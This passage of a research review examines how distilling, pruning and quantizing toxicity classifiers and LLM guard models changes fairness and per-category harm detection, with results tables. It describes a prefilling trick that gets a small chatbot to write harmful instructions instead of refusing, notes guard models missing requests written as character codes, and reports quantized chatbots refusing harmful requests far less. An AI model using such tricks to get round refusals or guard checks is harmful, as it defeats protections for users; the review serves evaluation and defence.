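*Can Model Compression Improve NLP Fairness* (2022) reported that distillation could make language models less biased, the opposite of what Ramesh and colleagues found a year later. In *Bridging Fairness and Environmental Sustainability in Natural Language Processing*, Hessenthaler, Strubell and colleagues (2022) attribute such disagreements largely to weak controls. Researchers often downloaded ready-made distilled models, so they could not control how those models were trained. Some also ignored random variation in training or relied on a single measure of bias.

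One of the models that Gee and colleagues downloaded, a six-layer TinyBERT, reached a worst-group accuracy of 72.74% on MultiNLI, well above full BERT's 64.06%. When they repeated the general distillation procedure themselves, their version reached only 53.96%. They suspect that the downloaded model had received additional training on MultiNLI, which would make its score a misleading measure of the effect of compression.

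Hessenthaler and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment, though it measured stereotyping rather than missed hate. They trained three BERT teachers from different random starts for each of two tasks, MultiNLI and judging how similar two sentences are. They then distilled students from each teacher, varying the number of layers, the width of the layers and the starting weights one at a time. In one test, the model receives the sentences "physician bought a car" and "woman bought a car". The first neither implies nor contradicts the second, so any answer other than "neutral" suggests a stereotype about physicians.

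Students with 12 layers, as many as their teachers, were about as accurate as the teachers but often more biased. Since the number of layers was the same, the added bias must come from the distillation procedure or chance. The teachers' own bias scores varied considerably. On most measures, bias was highest in students with four layers. Smaller students were mostly less biased, but their accuracy dropped more sharply. Changing the starting weights greatly affected both accuracy and bias.

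The amount of training data can also matter. *Extracting General-use Transformers for Low-resource Languages via Knowledge Distillation* (2025) describes a Filipino hate-speech classifier that beat its larger multilingual teacher by 1.86% in accuracy. A version distilled on 80% of the data fell 3.43% behind the teacher.

### Why fairness can improve while more harm gets through

Many fairness scores measure the gap between groups' error rates, and a gap can shrink because every group's results get worse. A classifier that flagged nothing, for example, would have no gap. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 10% of harmless comments that mention a minority and 4% of other harmless comments, and misses 20% of toxic comments of either kind. Suppose compression then lowers its toxicity scores, and the three figures become 3%, 1% and 40%. The gap in false-positive rates has narrowed from six points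 to two, but the classifier misses twice as many toxic comments.

When Ramesh and colleagues tested multilingual models on hateful tweets, the model that scored as fairest in English was barely better than guessing. Their fairness score, the equality difference, adds up how far each group's error rates are from the overall rates, so lower is fairer. XLM-R Large had the lowest difference between genders in English, at 0.004, but its AUC was 0.529, where 0.5 is guessing. Its macro-F1 was 0.218, which suggests that it gave nearly every tweet the same label. A small model distilled from it had a difference of 0.032, so it counted as more biased even though it detected hate much better, with an AUC of 0.701.

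The distilled version of multilingual BERT detected hate in English better than the full model (an AUC of 0.790 against 0.743), but its equality difference for gender, where lower is fairer, almost doubled from 0.043 to 0.084. In Portuguese, its macro-F1 fell from 0.539 to 0.513, while its equality difference for age improved from 0.194 to 0.031.

Attempts to reduce bias can involve the same trade-off. *Reproducibility Report* (2021) re-examines a method that trains hate-speech classifiers to rely less on group names. On *New York Times* text, lower false-positive rates came with poorer detection of hate.

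When compression makes a classifier flag more comments about minorities, its fairness score may get worse while its recall on abuse of those minorities improves.

### Implicit hate and dialect

No 2025 or 2026 study appears to have measured how much more implicit hate a hate-speech or toxicity classifier misses, or how much more harmless dialect it flags, after compression. Velcin's later talk on the same research project, *Auditing and mitigating biases in (compressed) LMs*, lists implicit hate among the remaining challenges.

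The closest recent work saves time without shrinking the model. *HatePrototypes* (Proskurina, Carpentier and Velcin, 2025) uses early exiting, in which a classifier stops processing a text as soon as an intermediate layer gives a clear enough answer. At each layer, the method averages the model's internal vectors separately for known hateful and harmless examples. A new text exits at the first layer where it is closer to one average than to the other by a set margin. The method worked for both explicit and implicit hate. *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?* (2026) instead sorts implicit hate by the information needed to recognize it, such as a hidden target or missing context, and sends each kind to a different processing module.

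These results don't show that a compressed classifier would do as well. With early exiting, a difficult text can still pass through every layer, whereas pruning removes layers for every text. Proskurina and colleagues argue that implicit hate needs deeper processing than explicit hate, which often contains obvious words. If so, removing layers should weaken detection of implicit hate more, but they did not test this.

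Uncompressed classifiers already struggle with some implicit hate. Models trained on other hate-speech datasets were only 40 to 58% accurate when Proskurina and colleagues tested them on posts containing implicit incitement. Many of these posts express hostility as a neutral statement or an appeal to group solidarity.

Dialect bias also exists before compression. In *How AI Fails* (2025), an uncompressed BERT toxicity classifier gave samples of African American English an average toxicity score of 0.28, compared with 0.15 for samples of standard American English.

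The only evidence on how compression changes such a bias comes from a different task, classifying sentences as positive or negative. Ramesh and colleagues used pairs of sentences with the same meaning in the two dialects and counted how often a model gave the two sentences different labels.

| Model | Pairs with different labels |
|---|---|
| BERT | 327 |
| BERT, 8-bit | 374 |
| DistilBERT | 402 |
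| BERT, 85% pruned | 487 |
| BERT, 90% pruned | 333 |
| RoBERTa | 343 |
| RoBERTa, 8-bit | 322 |

Compression usually increased the number of pairs judged differently in the two dialects, but heavier compression didn't always do more damage. Pruning 90% of BERT's weights did much less than pruning 85%. The total can also change little while the direction of the differences shifts. Quantizing the larger version of BERT to 8 bits raised its total only from 302 to 331, but the number of pairs it judged positive in standard English and negative in African American English more than doubled, from 72 to 156. If a toxicity classifier changed in the same way, it would wrongly flag more harmless comments by speakers of African American English.

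## Evidence from compressed guard models

Toxicity classifiers usually give a single verdict, but guard models also classify the kind of harm. Developers of guard models can therefore check whether a compressed version has become worse at detecting some categories than others. This check would test Premise 3, that uneven losses occur in guard models at the compression levels people deploy, and Premise 4, that the usual scores don't reveal them. Four groups of developers have published fairly detailed results for compressed guard models, but only one breaks them down by harm category.

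### Meta's 4-bit guard model for phones

Fedorov and colleagues built Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4 from Llama 3.2 1B, a general language model, which they shrank to about a seventh of its size.

| Step | Size afterward (gigabytes) |
|---|---|
| Starting point, with 16-bit weights | 2.8 |
| Prune from 16 layers to 12, and from 8,192 inner neurons per layer to 6,400 | 2.1 |
| Train the main matrices with 4-bit weights | 0.9 |
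| Round the embedding table to 4 bits | 0.5 |
| Keep 20 of about 128,000 output tokens | 0.4 |

The model also learned from an 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard. On English texts it reached an F1 of 0.904, slightly above the 0.899 of Llama Guard 3-1B, which Meta trained from the same starting point without compression. Results in the other eight languages were more mixed. Each column below lists the uncompressed model first.

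| Language | F1 | False-positive rate (%) | Estimated recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.899 → 0.904 | 9.0 → 8.4 | 89 → 89 |
| French | 0.939 → 0.873 | 1.2 → 7.2 | 90 → 83 |
| German | 0.851 → 0.847 | 6.0 → 13.5 | 79 → 83 |
| Italian | 0.897 → 0.897 | 11.1 → 11.1 | 90 → 90 |
| Spanish | 0.840 → 0.855 | 8.4 → 8.4 | 78 → 81 |
| Portuguese | 0.798 → 0.844 | 10.8 → 11.2 | 74 → 81 |
| Hindi | 0.815 → 0.782 | 8.8 → 10.4 | 75 → 71 |
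| Vietnamese | 0.819 → 0.825 | 9.9 → 13.0 | 76 → 79 |
| Indonesian | 0.875 → 0.833 | 8.3 → 12.1 | 84 → 80 |

Fedorov and colleagues published the first two measures but not recall. If a test set has h harmless texts for every harmful one, recall follows from the other two:

recall = F1 × (1 + h × false-positive rate) / (2 − F1).

The estimates assume equal numbers of harmful and harmless texts (h = 1).

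In German and Vietnamese, the compressed model seems to catch more harmful text than the uncompressed one but also block more harmless text. In French, Hindi and Indonesian, it both misses more harmful text and blocks more harmless text, unless the test set has well over two harmless texts for every harmful one. The developers say the compressed model matches or beats the uncompressed one in five of the eight other languages, but their figures support only four, because its performance in German fell slightly.

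The drop in French may partly reflect the uncompressed model's unusually good performance in that language. It wrongly flagged only 1.2% of harmless French texts, compared with 6 to 11% in the other languages, and its F1 nearly matched that of the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 (0.943). The compressed model's score in French is close to its scores in the other languages.

Languages are a rough stand-in for small groups in the data, and these results show that scores in other languages can fall while the English score holds steady. They don't show that scores fall most in the languages with the least training text. French probably had at least as much training text as Vietnamese, yet F1 fell in French and rose slightly in Vietnamese.

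These results also don't isolate the effect of compression, because Meta trained the two models separately and used distillation only for the compressed one. Distillation added 1.3 points of F1 on the developers' internal test data. If the gain were the same for English, the compressed model would have scored about 0.891 without distillation, slightly below the uncompressed model. Distillation may therefore have hidden a small loss in performance from compression.

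Llama Guard 3-1B also sets a modest standard on unfamiliar material. Kang and colleagues used GuardSet-X to test guard models against the policies of particular industries and regulators. The uncompressed 1-billion-parameter model caught 44 to 53% of violations in every domain, with a precision of about 50%, which random flagging would achieve on a balanced test. The model may not be able to apply such policies, or the test format may not have suited it.

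Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4 can label content with 14 harm categories, and Meta's internal test set follows a hazard taxonomy from MLCommons. Fedorov and colleagues could probably have computed scores for each category, but their paper includes none, so operators cannot tell from it whether the compressed model detects self-harm or privacy violations as well as the uncompressed one.

### Seven harm categories before and after distillation

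Only da Cruz Filho and colleagues report guard-model results by harm category. They trained smaller models, called students, on the verdicts of Llama Guard 3-8B. One student, based on Qwen2.5-0.5B (half a billion parameters), writes its verdict as text. Two others, DistilBERT (66 million parameters) and MiniLM (22 million), are encoders, which read the text once and return a separate score for each category. The table gives F1 on 1,176 test prompts.

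| Category (test prompts) | Llama Guard 3-8B | Qwen2.5-0.5B | DistilBERT | MiniLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm (200) | 0.775 | 0.698 | 0.703 | 0.668 |
| Hate and defamation (200) | 0.513 | 0.463 | 0.482 | 0.480 |
| Sexual content (300) | 0.734 | 0.631 | 0.646 | 0.664 |
| Self-harm (100) | 0.684 | 0.542 | 0.671 | 0.663 |
| Sensitive information (200) | 0.389 | 0.416 | 0.366 | 0.424 |
| Harmful advice (76) | 0.416 | 0.419 | 0.309 | 0.294 |
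| Illicit acts (100) | 0.384 | 0.354 | 0.323 | 0.296 |
| **Macro-F1** | 0.556 | 0.503 | 0.500 | 0.499 |

The three students' macro-F1 scores differ by only 0.004, so an operator who compared only those would consider the models interchangeable. But the Qwen student scores 0.129 lower than DistilBERT on self-harm and 0.110 higher on harmful advice. This is good evidence for Premise 4, since macro-F1 is the average meant to keep weak results on small categories from being hidden. The exact gaps are uncertain. With 100 prompts, for example, a recall of 68% has a margin of error of about nine points either way.

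Rarity doesn't explain which categories lost the most F1. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues describe two categories, self-harm and sensitive information, as short of training data. Across the three student models, F1 fell by an average of 0.023 in these two categories and 0.069 in the other five. Only the Qwen student lost much on self-harm, and two of the three students improved on sensitive information.

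The developers' corrections for rare categories probably explain much of this. They gave those categories extra weight. They also added the "sensitive information" label to 1,711 prompts that deliberately contained personal data, because the teacher often missed it. When they removed the extra weighting from a small test network, its F1 on self-harm fell more than twice as much as its average F1 across categories, and its overall recall on harmful prompts fell from 49% to 26%. Without such corrections, a distilled guard model can do much worse on a rare category, although in this case the drop in overall scores would also have made the problem clear.

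That experiment trained each version only once, so smaller changes mean little. Adding about 22,000 prompts from sources that prohibit commercial use raised F1 on self-harm by 0.071. Leaving out the label corrections raised it by 0.049, even though those corrections had little to do with self-harm.

Part of the difference between the students comes from how readily they flag any prompt, harmful or not. All 1,176 prompts in the table are harmful, so the table doesn't show how often a model flags harmless text. Separate tests measure this on 600 harmless prompts, and measure missed harms on 5,761 harmful prompts, including those in the table.

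| Model | Harmful prompts flagged (%) | Harmless prompts flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3-8B | 73.6 | 4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 70.8 | 3.8 |
| DistilBERT | 77.1 | 10.3 |

DistilBERT catches more harmful prompts than its teacher but wrongly flags more than twice as many harmless ones. MiniLM flags 20.7% of the harmless prompts. A simple model based on short word and character sequences scored a macro-F1 of 0.529, higher than all three students in the category table, but flagged 25.2% of harmless prompts. The encoders' good results on self-harm are therefore partly because they flag prompts more readily. The Qwen student flags prompts slightly less readily than its teacher, and a lower threshold might recover some of its loss on self-harm. The researchers kept every threshold at 0.5 because the data they would have used to adjust it contained no harmless prompts, so adjusting it would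 have favored overflagging.

Another possible explanation is the design of the Qwen student. The extra weights suit encoders, which have a separate output for each category, but it is unclear how well they work for a model that writes its verdict as text.

The teacher was also compressed. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues stored the weights of Llama Guard 3-8B in 4 bits while it labelled the training prompts, so that it would fit on a graphics card with eight gigabytes of memory. The students may have inherited mistakes that this rounding introduced. A second set of students, trained on labels from the 16-bit version, would have shown whether this mattered.

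### Category definitions or model size

Da Cruz Filho and colleagues conclude that category definitions limit detection more than model size does. Their main evidence comes from the harmful advice category, where F1 is about 0.20 and recall about 14% across the full set of harmful prompts. The 8-billion-parameter teacher does as badly as a 4-million-parameter network.

Their definition covers poor medical, legal and financial advice, but also any other harm presented as advice. Models tend to classify prompts of this second kind as safe, because the advice doesn't look harmful by itself, or under the crime the advice would help someone commit. The researchers propose limiting the category to specialized advice and moving the other prompts to the category of the act involved.

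The shared failure is weaker evidence than it seems, because students of any size tend to copy their teacher's mistakes. The teacher, Llama Guard 3, was also at a disadvantage because its own category covers only specialized advice, and the researchers scored it against a broader one. A fairer test would give a large guard model the broader definition in its prompt and see whether detection improved. If it did, the mismatch between the two policies would explain the failure, rather than the category itself.

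The definition could also explain why every model scores poorly, but it would not explain any loss from distillation. On the 76 prompts about harmful advice in the category table, the two encoders scored 0.107 and 0.122 lower than the teacher, while the larger Qwen student matched it. The definition was the same for all of them, so the difference must come from size, design or training.

### The same student at 8 bits

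The researchers also rounded the trained Qwen student's weights to 8 bits to make it run faster on an ordinary processor. Its macro-F1 fell from 0.503 to 0.467. This comparison is closer to a controlled test than the distillation results are, because both versions had the same training.

They published no category scores for the 8-bit version. Even if no category improved, self-harm alone could have lost about 0.25.

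Da Cruz Filho and colleagues attribute the drop to prompts near the decision threshold. That fits the account of rounding as noise, but the drop is large for 8-bit weights, which added little noise to the classifier Khan and Tiwari studied. Other differences may have contributed, since the researchers merged the student's trained adapter (a small set of added weights) into the main model before running the 8-bit version in different software, llama.cpp. Details of a test can also shift these scores. The teacher's macro-F1 was 0.517 when the researchers were choosing a teacher and 0.556 in the final evaluation.

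Here the overall score did show a loss, which counts against Premise 4. But the per-category figures are for the full-precision student, and an operator with an ordinary processor would be more likely to install the 8-bit version.

### A student that beats its teacher on average

*HarmAug* (Lee, Seong and colleagues, 2024) reports that a student model with 435 million parameters outperforms Llama Guard 3-8B. To give the student a wider range of harmful examples than existing datasets contain, the researchers asked a small chatbot to invent harmful instructions. They supplied the first words of its answer so that it continued the sentence instead of refusing, which raised the share of successful attempts from 13% to 97%. Other models wrote a refusal and a harmful reply to each of the resulting 100,000 instructions, and Llama Guard 3 labelled the results as harmful or harmless.

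The next table compares teacher and student on four benchmarks. AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve, which doesn't depend on a particular threshold.

| Benchmark | F1, teacher → student | AUPRC, teacher → student |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation data | 0.806 → 0.724 | 0.887 → 0.879 |
| ToxicChat | 0.486 → 0.628 | 0.482 → 0.755 |
| HarmBench | 0.855 → 0.833 | 0.900 → 0.884 |
| WildGuardMix | 0.685 → 0.758 | 0.813 → 0.827 |
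| **Average** | 0.708 → 0.736 | 0.772 → 0.836 |

The higher average F1 combines a large gain on ToxicChat, which consists of prompts from real users, with a clear loss on OpenAI's data. Most of that loss may come from the threshold, since AUPRC on the same data fell by only 0.008. An operator whose traffic resembled OpenAI's data could perhaps recover it by adjusting the threshold, but wouldn't notice the loss from the average alone.

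The student had an advantage unrelated to compression. Its training gave equal weight to imitating the teacher and to matching the labels in the data, which included the training portion of WildGuardMix, so it could learn patterns the teacher had not learned. Even without the invented instructions, the student's average F1 was 0.727, higher than the teacher's. Adding the instructions raised F1 by only 0.008, about as much as scores vary between training runs, but raised AUPRC much more, from 0.796 to 0.836.

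A comparison between students of different sizes says more about compression. Lee and colleagues trained four versions of the same design, DeBERTa, on the same data and repeated each training run three times. These are the results for the largest and smallest:

| Benchmark | F1, 435 million → 71 million | Change |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 0.833 → 0.795 | −0.038 |
| WildGuardMix | 0.758 → 0.703 | −0.055 |
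| OpenAI's moderation data | 0.724 → 0.648 | −0.076 |
| ToxicChat | 0.628 → 0.432 | −0.196 |

The smaller student lost five times as much F1 on ToxicChat as on HarmBench. A different threshold would not remove the whole difference, because AUPRC also fell more on ToxicChat (0.128) than on HarmBench (0.046). The two benchmarks with the largest losses contain only prompts, while the other two pair each prompt with a reply. A harmful reply may make the harm easier for a small model to recognize.

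This is some of the best evidence that shrinking a guard model, with nothing else changed, weakens its detection more on some kinds of text than on others. It doesn't show that detection of rare or subtle harms weakens most. The researchers reduced every label to harmful or harmless, so nobody can tell from these scores which harms the smallest student missed on ToxicChat.

Neither the student nor the teacher could reliably recognize harmful requests written as numerical character codes, and both had an AUPRC below 0.5 on 25 such examples. After further training on these examples, the student's score rose above 0.9, while the teacher still performed poorly. The researchers appear to have tested both models on the same examples they used for training, so the result may show memorization more than a general ability to decode such requests. Still, a small guard model takes less time to retrain,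 which could help an operator who discovers a missed category after deployment.

### Pruned guard models from IBM and Meta

IBM made a smaller guard model by removing about 30% of the parameters of Granite Guardian 3.1 8B, according to IBM's model card *Granite Guardian 3.2 5B*. In an earlier version of the card, IBM Research explains that the developers removed the layers that changed their input least, as Fedorov and colleagues did. They considered only layers 10 to 30 for removal, to protect the early layers, which extract features from the text, and the last ones, which make the decision.

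They first removed 10 of the 40 layers and retrained the model on 80% of its original training data, then removed two more layers and retrained it again. In experiments with an earlier 8-billion-parameter version, removing all 12 layers at once gave an AUC of 0.867 on harm benchmarks, while removing them in two rounds gave 0.884. The two-round procedure also included more training, so its advantage may not come from gradual pruning alone.

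The first release of the pruned model had an overall F1 of 0.795 on harm benchmarks, compared with 0.80 for the full model. AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.84 on tests of whether a chatbot's answer sticks to its source material. A later IBM Research article, *IBM's safety checkers top a new AI benchmark*, nevertheless describes the pruned model as 1.4 times as fast "without any loss in accuracy". The current release, which IBM also trained to judge longer conversations, has an overall F1 of 0.784, a larger drop from the first release than the first release had from the full model.

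Because the two models share training data and risk definitions, comparing them by harm category would test Premise 3 almost directly. However, two studies have each tested only one of them, on incompatible benchmarks. Harsh and colleagues measured an 8-billion-parameter Granite Guardian by harm category and found a recall of 93% on self-harm and 52% on threats. Kang and colleagues tested the 5-billion-parameter version on GuardSet-X, along with a 3-billion-parameter Granite Guardian.

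The 3-billion-parameter model's results show how much an F1 score can hide about this family, though the model can't replace the missing original. The table gives recall and F1 in five of GuardSet-X's 12 domains and subdomains, and the average over all 12.

| Domain | Recall, 3B (%) | Recall, 5B (%) | F1, 3B | F1, 5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 74.3 | 50.7 | 80.2 | 66.8 |
| Streaming services | 82.5 | 61.4 | 71.9 | 67.4 |
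| Human resources at service companies | 89.1 | 80.4 | 80.1 | 84.6 |
| Code generation | 54.6 | 50.9 | 63.8 | 64.0 |
| Cybersecurity | 90.0 | 89.5 | 85.0 | 87.7 |
| **Average of all 12** | 82.0 | 70.0 | 76.5 | 74.7 |

The pruned model's average F1 is less than two points below the smaller model's, but its recall is 12 points lower. In law, it misses almost half the violations, about twice as many as the smaller model. In human resources, it misses more violations but has the better F1. Even if pruning had lowered the original model's recall by a similar amount, IBM's overall F1 could have stayed almost the same.

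Meta's Llama Guard 4 is also pruned. Harsh and colleagues list its source as Llama 4, a general language model that Meta pruned and then trained as a guard model, so no unpruned guard model exists for comparison. Its recall ranges from 12% on profanity to 82% on self-harm, the category with the fewest test items. Pruning may have contributed to this unevenness, but so could Meta's policy and training data. Harsh and colleagues found almost no relationship between size and recall across their 14 guard models (a correlation of 0.21, well within chance), which is another reason not to infer the effects of compression by comparing unrelated models.

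### What developers publish about compressed versions

For guard models, Premise 4 largely holds. The next table summarizes the scores that developers published for the compressed versions themselves.

| Compressed guard model | Published scores | By harm category? |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4 | F1 and false-positive rate in nine languages | No |
| HarmAug student | F1 and AUPRC on four benchmarks | No |
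| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | F1 on harm benchmarks, and an overall F1 | No |
| Students of da Cruz Filho and colleagues, full precision | F1 in seven categories, recall, false-positive rate | Yes |
| Their Qwen student, 8 bits | Macro-F1 | No |

Developers published scores by language or benchmark that revealed several of the uneven results above, which a single average would have hidden. But a benchmark usually mixes many harms. IBM reports F1 scores from 0.43 to 1.00 for Granite Guardian 3.2 5B, depending on the benchmark. All of these scores use a general definition of harm, although the model can also check separately for social bias, violence or sexual content.

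Operators who download a quantized copy often get no scores for it. One copy of IBM's pruned model, *granite guardian 3.2 5b exl2*, reprints IBM's original card, so its benchmark figures describe the model before quantization. IBM's own quantized release, *granite-guardian-3.2-5b-GGUF*, repeats the original model's summary and refers readers to that model's card. TensorBlock's *ibm-granite/granite-guardian-3.2-5b* offers several quantized files with generic labels about loss of quality. These labels describe the compression format, so operators can't learn from them whether this guard model misses more threats after quantization.

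Such copies have been compressed twice, since IBM pruned the model before anyone quantized it. An operator who relies on the claim that pruning did not reduce accuracy, and on a benchmark score from before quantization, has no measurement of the quantized model they will run.

### The comparison that is still missing

Nobody appears to have published a controlled test comparing a guard model's detection of each harm category before and after quantization, so Premise 3 remains unproven for this simplest and least resource-intensive form of compression. Results from distilled students make it plausible that detection would decline more for some harms than others, but those students are new models, and their performance held up better in the two categories with the least training data than in the rest. The 8-bit toxicity classifiers that lost 15 to 17 points of accuracy on their worst group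 suggest that careless rounding is a real risk, although they have older designs and broader labels.

Such a test would need no new training, because several full-size guard models are public and an evaluator could quantize one of them. Most of the effort would go into collecting enough labelled examples of the rare harms.

The closest published work concerns general-purpose models, not guard models. *Silent Alarm* (2026) introduces a method for comparing how well these models detect danger at different levels of quantization, and tests it on models from the Gemma and Qwen families. On one of its measures, 8-bit quantization had an effect close to zero. This is mildly reassuring about 8-bit guard models, because many are built from the same kinds of language model. But a model can detect danger internally and still give the wrong verdict, just as a chatbot can detect that a request is harmful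 and answer it anyway.

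## What compressed general-purpose language models show

Developers usually make a guard model by further training a general-purpose language model. Meta built Llama Guard 3-8B on Llama 3.1 8B, Alibaba built Qwen3Guard on Qwen3, and Google built ShieldGemma on Gemma 2. Researchers have compressed general models much more often than guard models, and several have broken down the results by demographic group or by how well known a fact is. Their findings are only indirect evidence about guard models, because the tasks differ.

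### Which findings carry over

A guard model has to recognize harm, but a chatbot can recognize that a request is harmful and still answer it, so fewer refusals after compression don't necessarily mean worse recognition. Stereotype tests also differ from a guard model's task, because they measure which of two answers gets the higher probability, often when neither is correct, whereas a guard model's verdict is right or wrong. Recalling a fact requires stored information about a particular person or place, which detecting an open threat does not. The closest equivalent in a guard model is knowledge of coded terms, since a model is unlikely to flag an obscure slur if it hasn't learned what the word means.

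Guard training may also change how well a model withstands compression. Because this training focuses on a single decision, a guard model's scores may lie further from the threshold than a general model's. Compression should still disturb both models by similar amounts, because the same rounding method introduces errors of about the same size into similar weights. Studies of general models are therefore better evidence of how unevenly compression acts, and of which summary scores hide this, than of how many harmful texts a guard model will miss.

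### Rare facts and common facts

In *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether compressed models lose rare facts before common ones. They applied 11 quantization and pruning methods to Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, at 35 settings per model. They divided the roughly 14,000 questions in their main test, PopQA, into three equal groups by the Wikipedia page views of each question's subject. Before compression, Llama answered 26% of the questions correctly, and its accuracy was about 30 percentage points higher on the most popular subjects than on the rest.

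Because accuracy before compression differs so much between common and rare facts, the result can depend on how one measures the loss, as it did for the blond men in CelebA. Suppose a model correctly answers 46% of questions about common facts and 16% of those about rare facts. The table shows two possible outcomes of compressing it.

| Outcome | Facts | Accuracy afterward | Points lost | Share of accuracy kept |
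|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Common | 41% | 5 | 89% |
| A | Rare | 13% | 3 | 81% |
| B | Common | 37% | 9 | 80% |
| B | Rare | 14% | 2 | 88% |

Accuracy on common facts falls by more points in both outcomes, partly because it starts higher. But in outcome A, accuracy on rare facts falls by a larger proportion, which the point drops alone don't show.

Wu and colleagues found the pattern of outcome B in almost every setting on PopQA. Compressed models kept a larger share of their accuracy on rare facts than on the test as a whole in 104 of 105 settings, and a smaller share on common facts in 92. The differences were small under three standard 4-bit methods, at most 5.3 points from the overall share. When the researchers pruned half the individual weights, the share kept on rare facts was 16 to 28 points above the overall share. Results were weaker on a second test, with questions about films,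 books, academic work and general topics. The share kept on rare facts was again above the overall share in 93 settings, but the share kept on common facts was below it in only 49.

Guessing may explain part of this. A model can often guess an athlete's sport or a town's country from the name, and it may still guess correctly after compression. If half of the 16% were guesses that survived compression, a fall to 14% would mean that the model had lost a quarter of the rare facts it had stored, rather than an eighth.

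Even so, the results are evidence against the idea that compression generally erases rare knowledge first. They also conflict with the chest X-ray studies, in which compression generally harmed detection of rarer diseases sooner. The choice of measure cannot explain the conflict, because Holste and colleagues also used relative losses. Like the rare diseases, a guard model's scarce categories have few labelled examples, but the underlying language model may know the subject well.

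Many individual answers also changed while overall accuracy stayed stable. After 4-bit quantization with GPTQ, a method that uses calibration data to limit rounding errors, Llama wrongly answered 22% of the PopQA questions it had previously answered correctly. Since overall accuracy fell much less, many other answers must have changed from wrong to right. The model's median confidence in the new errors was 0.50 for rare facts and 0.60 for common ones, even after the researchers adjusted its confidence to match its accuracy. An operator who reviewed only low-confidence answers would have missed many of these errors.

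### Group shifts behind a stable bias score

Wu and colleagues also measured stereotyping with WinoBias, a set of sentences that link male or female pronouns to 40 occupations. The bias score is the share of cases in which a model rates the stereotypical version as more likely. Quantizing Llama to 3 bits with OmniQuant raised this share by about 6 points for male pronouns and lowered it by about 4 for female pronouns, so the overall change was close to zero.

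The two shifts could be partly chance. In some other settings, the 95% interval around the *overall* change was 7 to 17 points wide, and an interval based on half the sentences would normally be wider. The largest shifts need more caution. After one kind of pruning, Llama's bias score for female secretaries fell by 53.1 points, while its overall score fell by 2.2. The 53.1-point drop is consistent with a net change in just 17 of 32 sentences, and the researchers picked out this result as the largest among many occupations and settings.

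Xu, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Perplexity*, had already found that scores for particular groups shifted while the average stayed stable. They tested the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on BBQ, a set of questions that invite stereotyped answers about nine kinds of group. With 8-bit quantization, the bias score rose by 9.4 for age and fell by 1.2 for combinations of race and gender. With AWQ, a 4-bit method that protects the weights most important on calibration data, it rose by 10.6 and fell by 1.5. Independent rounding noise is unlikely to produce such similar shifts twice. The age questions may share a weakness, or the uncompressed model may have run under slightly different conditions.

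Xu and colleagues found that, even before compression, Llama 2 predicted African American English less well than standard English. Pruning and quantization worsened its predictions in both dialects without narrowing the gap. With half its weights removed, the model still predicted standard English better than the uncompressed model predicted African American English.

*Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on how group shifts arise. The researchers tested ten models and 50 quantized versions of them on 13 datasets, comparing each quantized model's answers with the original's. On two multiple-choice datasets, 13 to 14% of answers changed even where the overall bias score did not change significantly. Answers about which the original model was uncertain changed 10 to 20% of the time, while on most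 datasets fewer than 2% of confident answers changed. When the researchers trained models to be less certain, more answers changed.

This is what we would expect if rounding acts as noise near a threshold. Rounding to 8 bits significantly changed about 2% of the summary bias scores, compared with 9 to 13% for the 4-bit methods.

The changes had no consistent direction. In one 4-bit version of the smallest Qwen 2.5 model, biased answers about men rose by 18.6%, but the average rise over all models was 1.6%. In a version of the largest Qwen 2.5 model, biased answers about short people fell by 14.1%, compared with an average fall of 1.1%. These results support the premise that compression changes some predictions far more than others. They give little support to the premise that the changes mainly affect minorities, since the largest increase was for men.

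Two of the 13 datasets test whether a model can recognize toxic or stereotyping text, which is close to a guard model's job. On one of them, Hua and colleagues found that quantization affected larger Qwen 2.5 models less, although size made no consistent difference across all datasets. If quantization also affects larger guard models less, the smallest ones need the most careful testing.

### Good answers and fewer refusals

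Developers of compressed chatbots often check the quality of answers first and test safety later, if at all. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested this shortcut on 51 combinations of model and number format, using six models of up to about 7 billion parameters. In nine of these combinations, quality fell by no more than 2 points while refusals of harmful requests fell by at least 10. In the table, quality is the similarity between a model's answers and reference answers.

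| Model | Quantization | Quality (points) | Refusals (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ, 4-bit | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ, 4-bit | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ, 4-bit | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ, 4-bit | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ, 4-bit | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ, 4-bit | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | llama.cpp, 3-bit | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ, 4-bit | −0.3 | −12.3 |
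| Qwen 2.5 7B | llama.cpp, 2-bit | +2.4 | −12.3 |

An AI model judged the refusals. A second AI judge agreed with it on 90% of items and did not remove any of these cases from the list.

The number of bits alone does not explain the losses. Seven of the 11 versions made with GPTQ or AWQ are on the list, but none of the six made with a 4-bit format from llama.cpp are. In that format, the refusal rates measured by the first judge changed by at most 2.7 points. An operator therefore learns little about how a model will behave from the label "4-bit" alone.

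The two largest drops occurred in Llama 3.2 1B, the model from which Meta made its 1-billion-parameter guard models. Guard training could make those models more robust, so they may not lose as much detection. But an operator who quantizes one of them with GPTQ or AWQ has good reason to measure its recall before using it.

The audit cannot show that the models became worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, because its safety tests did not measure refusals of harmless requests. A model that refused both kinds less often would give the same results. The equivalent in a guard model would be a shift in scores, which a new threshold might correct.

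Kadadekar also reports that in all 36 pairings of a quality measure with a safety measure, the correlation was positive for some models and negative for others. The nine cases are better evidence that a quality score can miss a safety loss, because mixed signs would be common by chance. If six independent correlations were each as likely to be positive as negative, they would include both signs 97% of the time.

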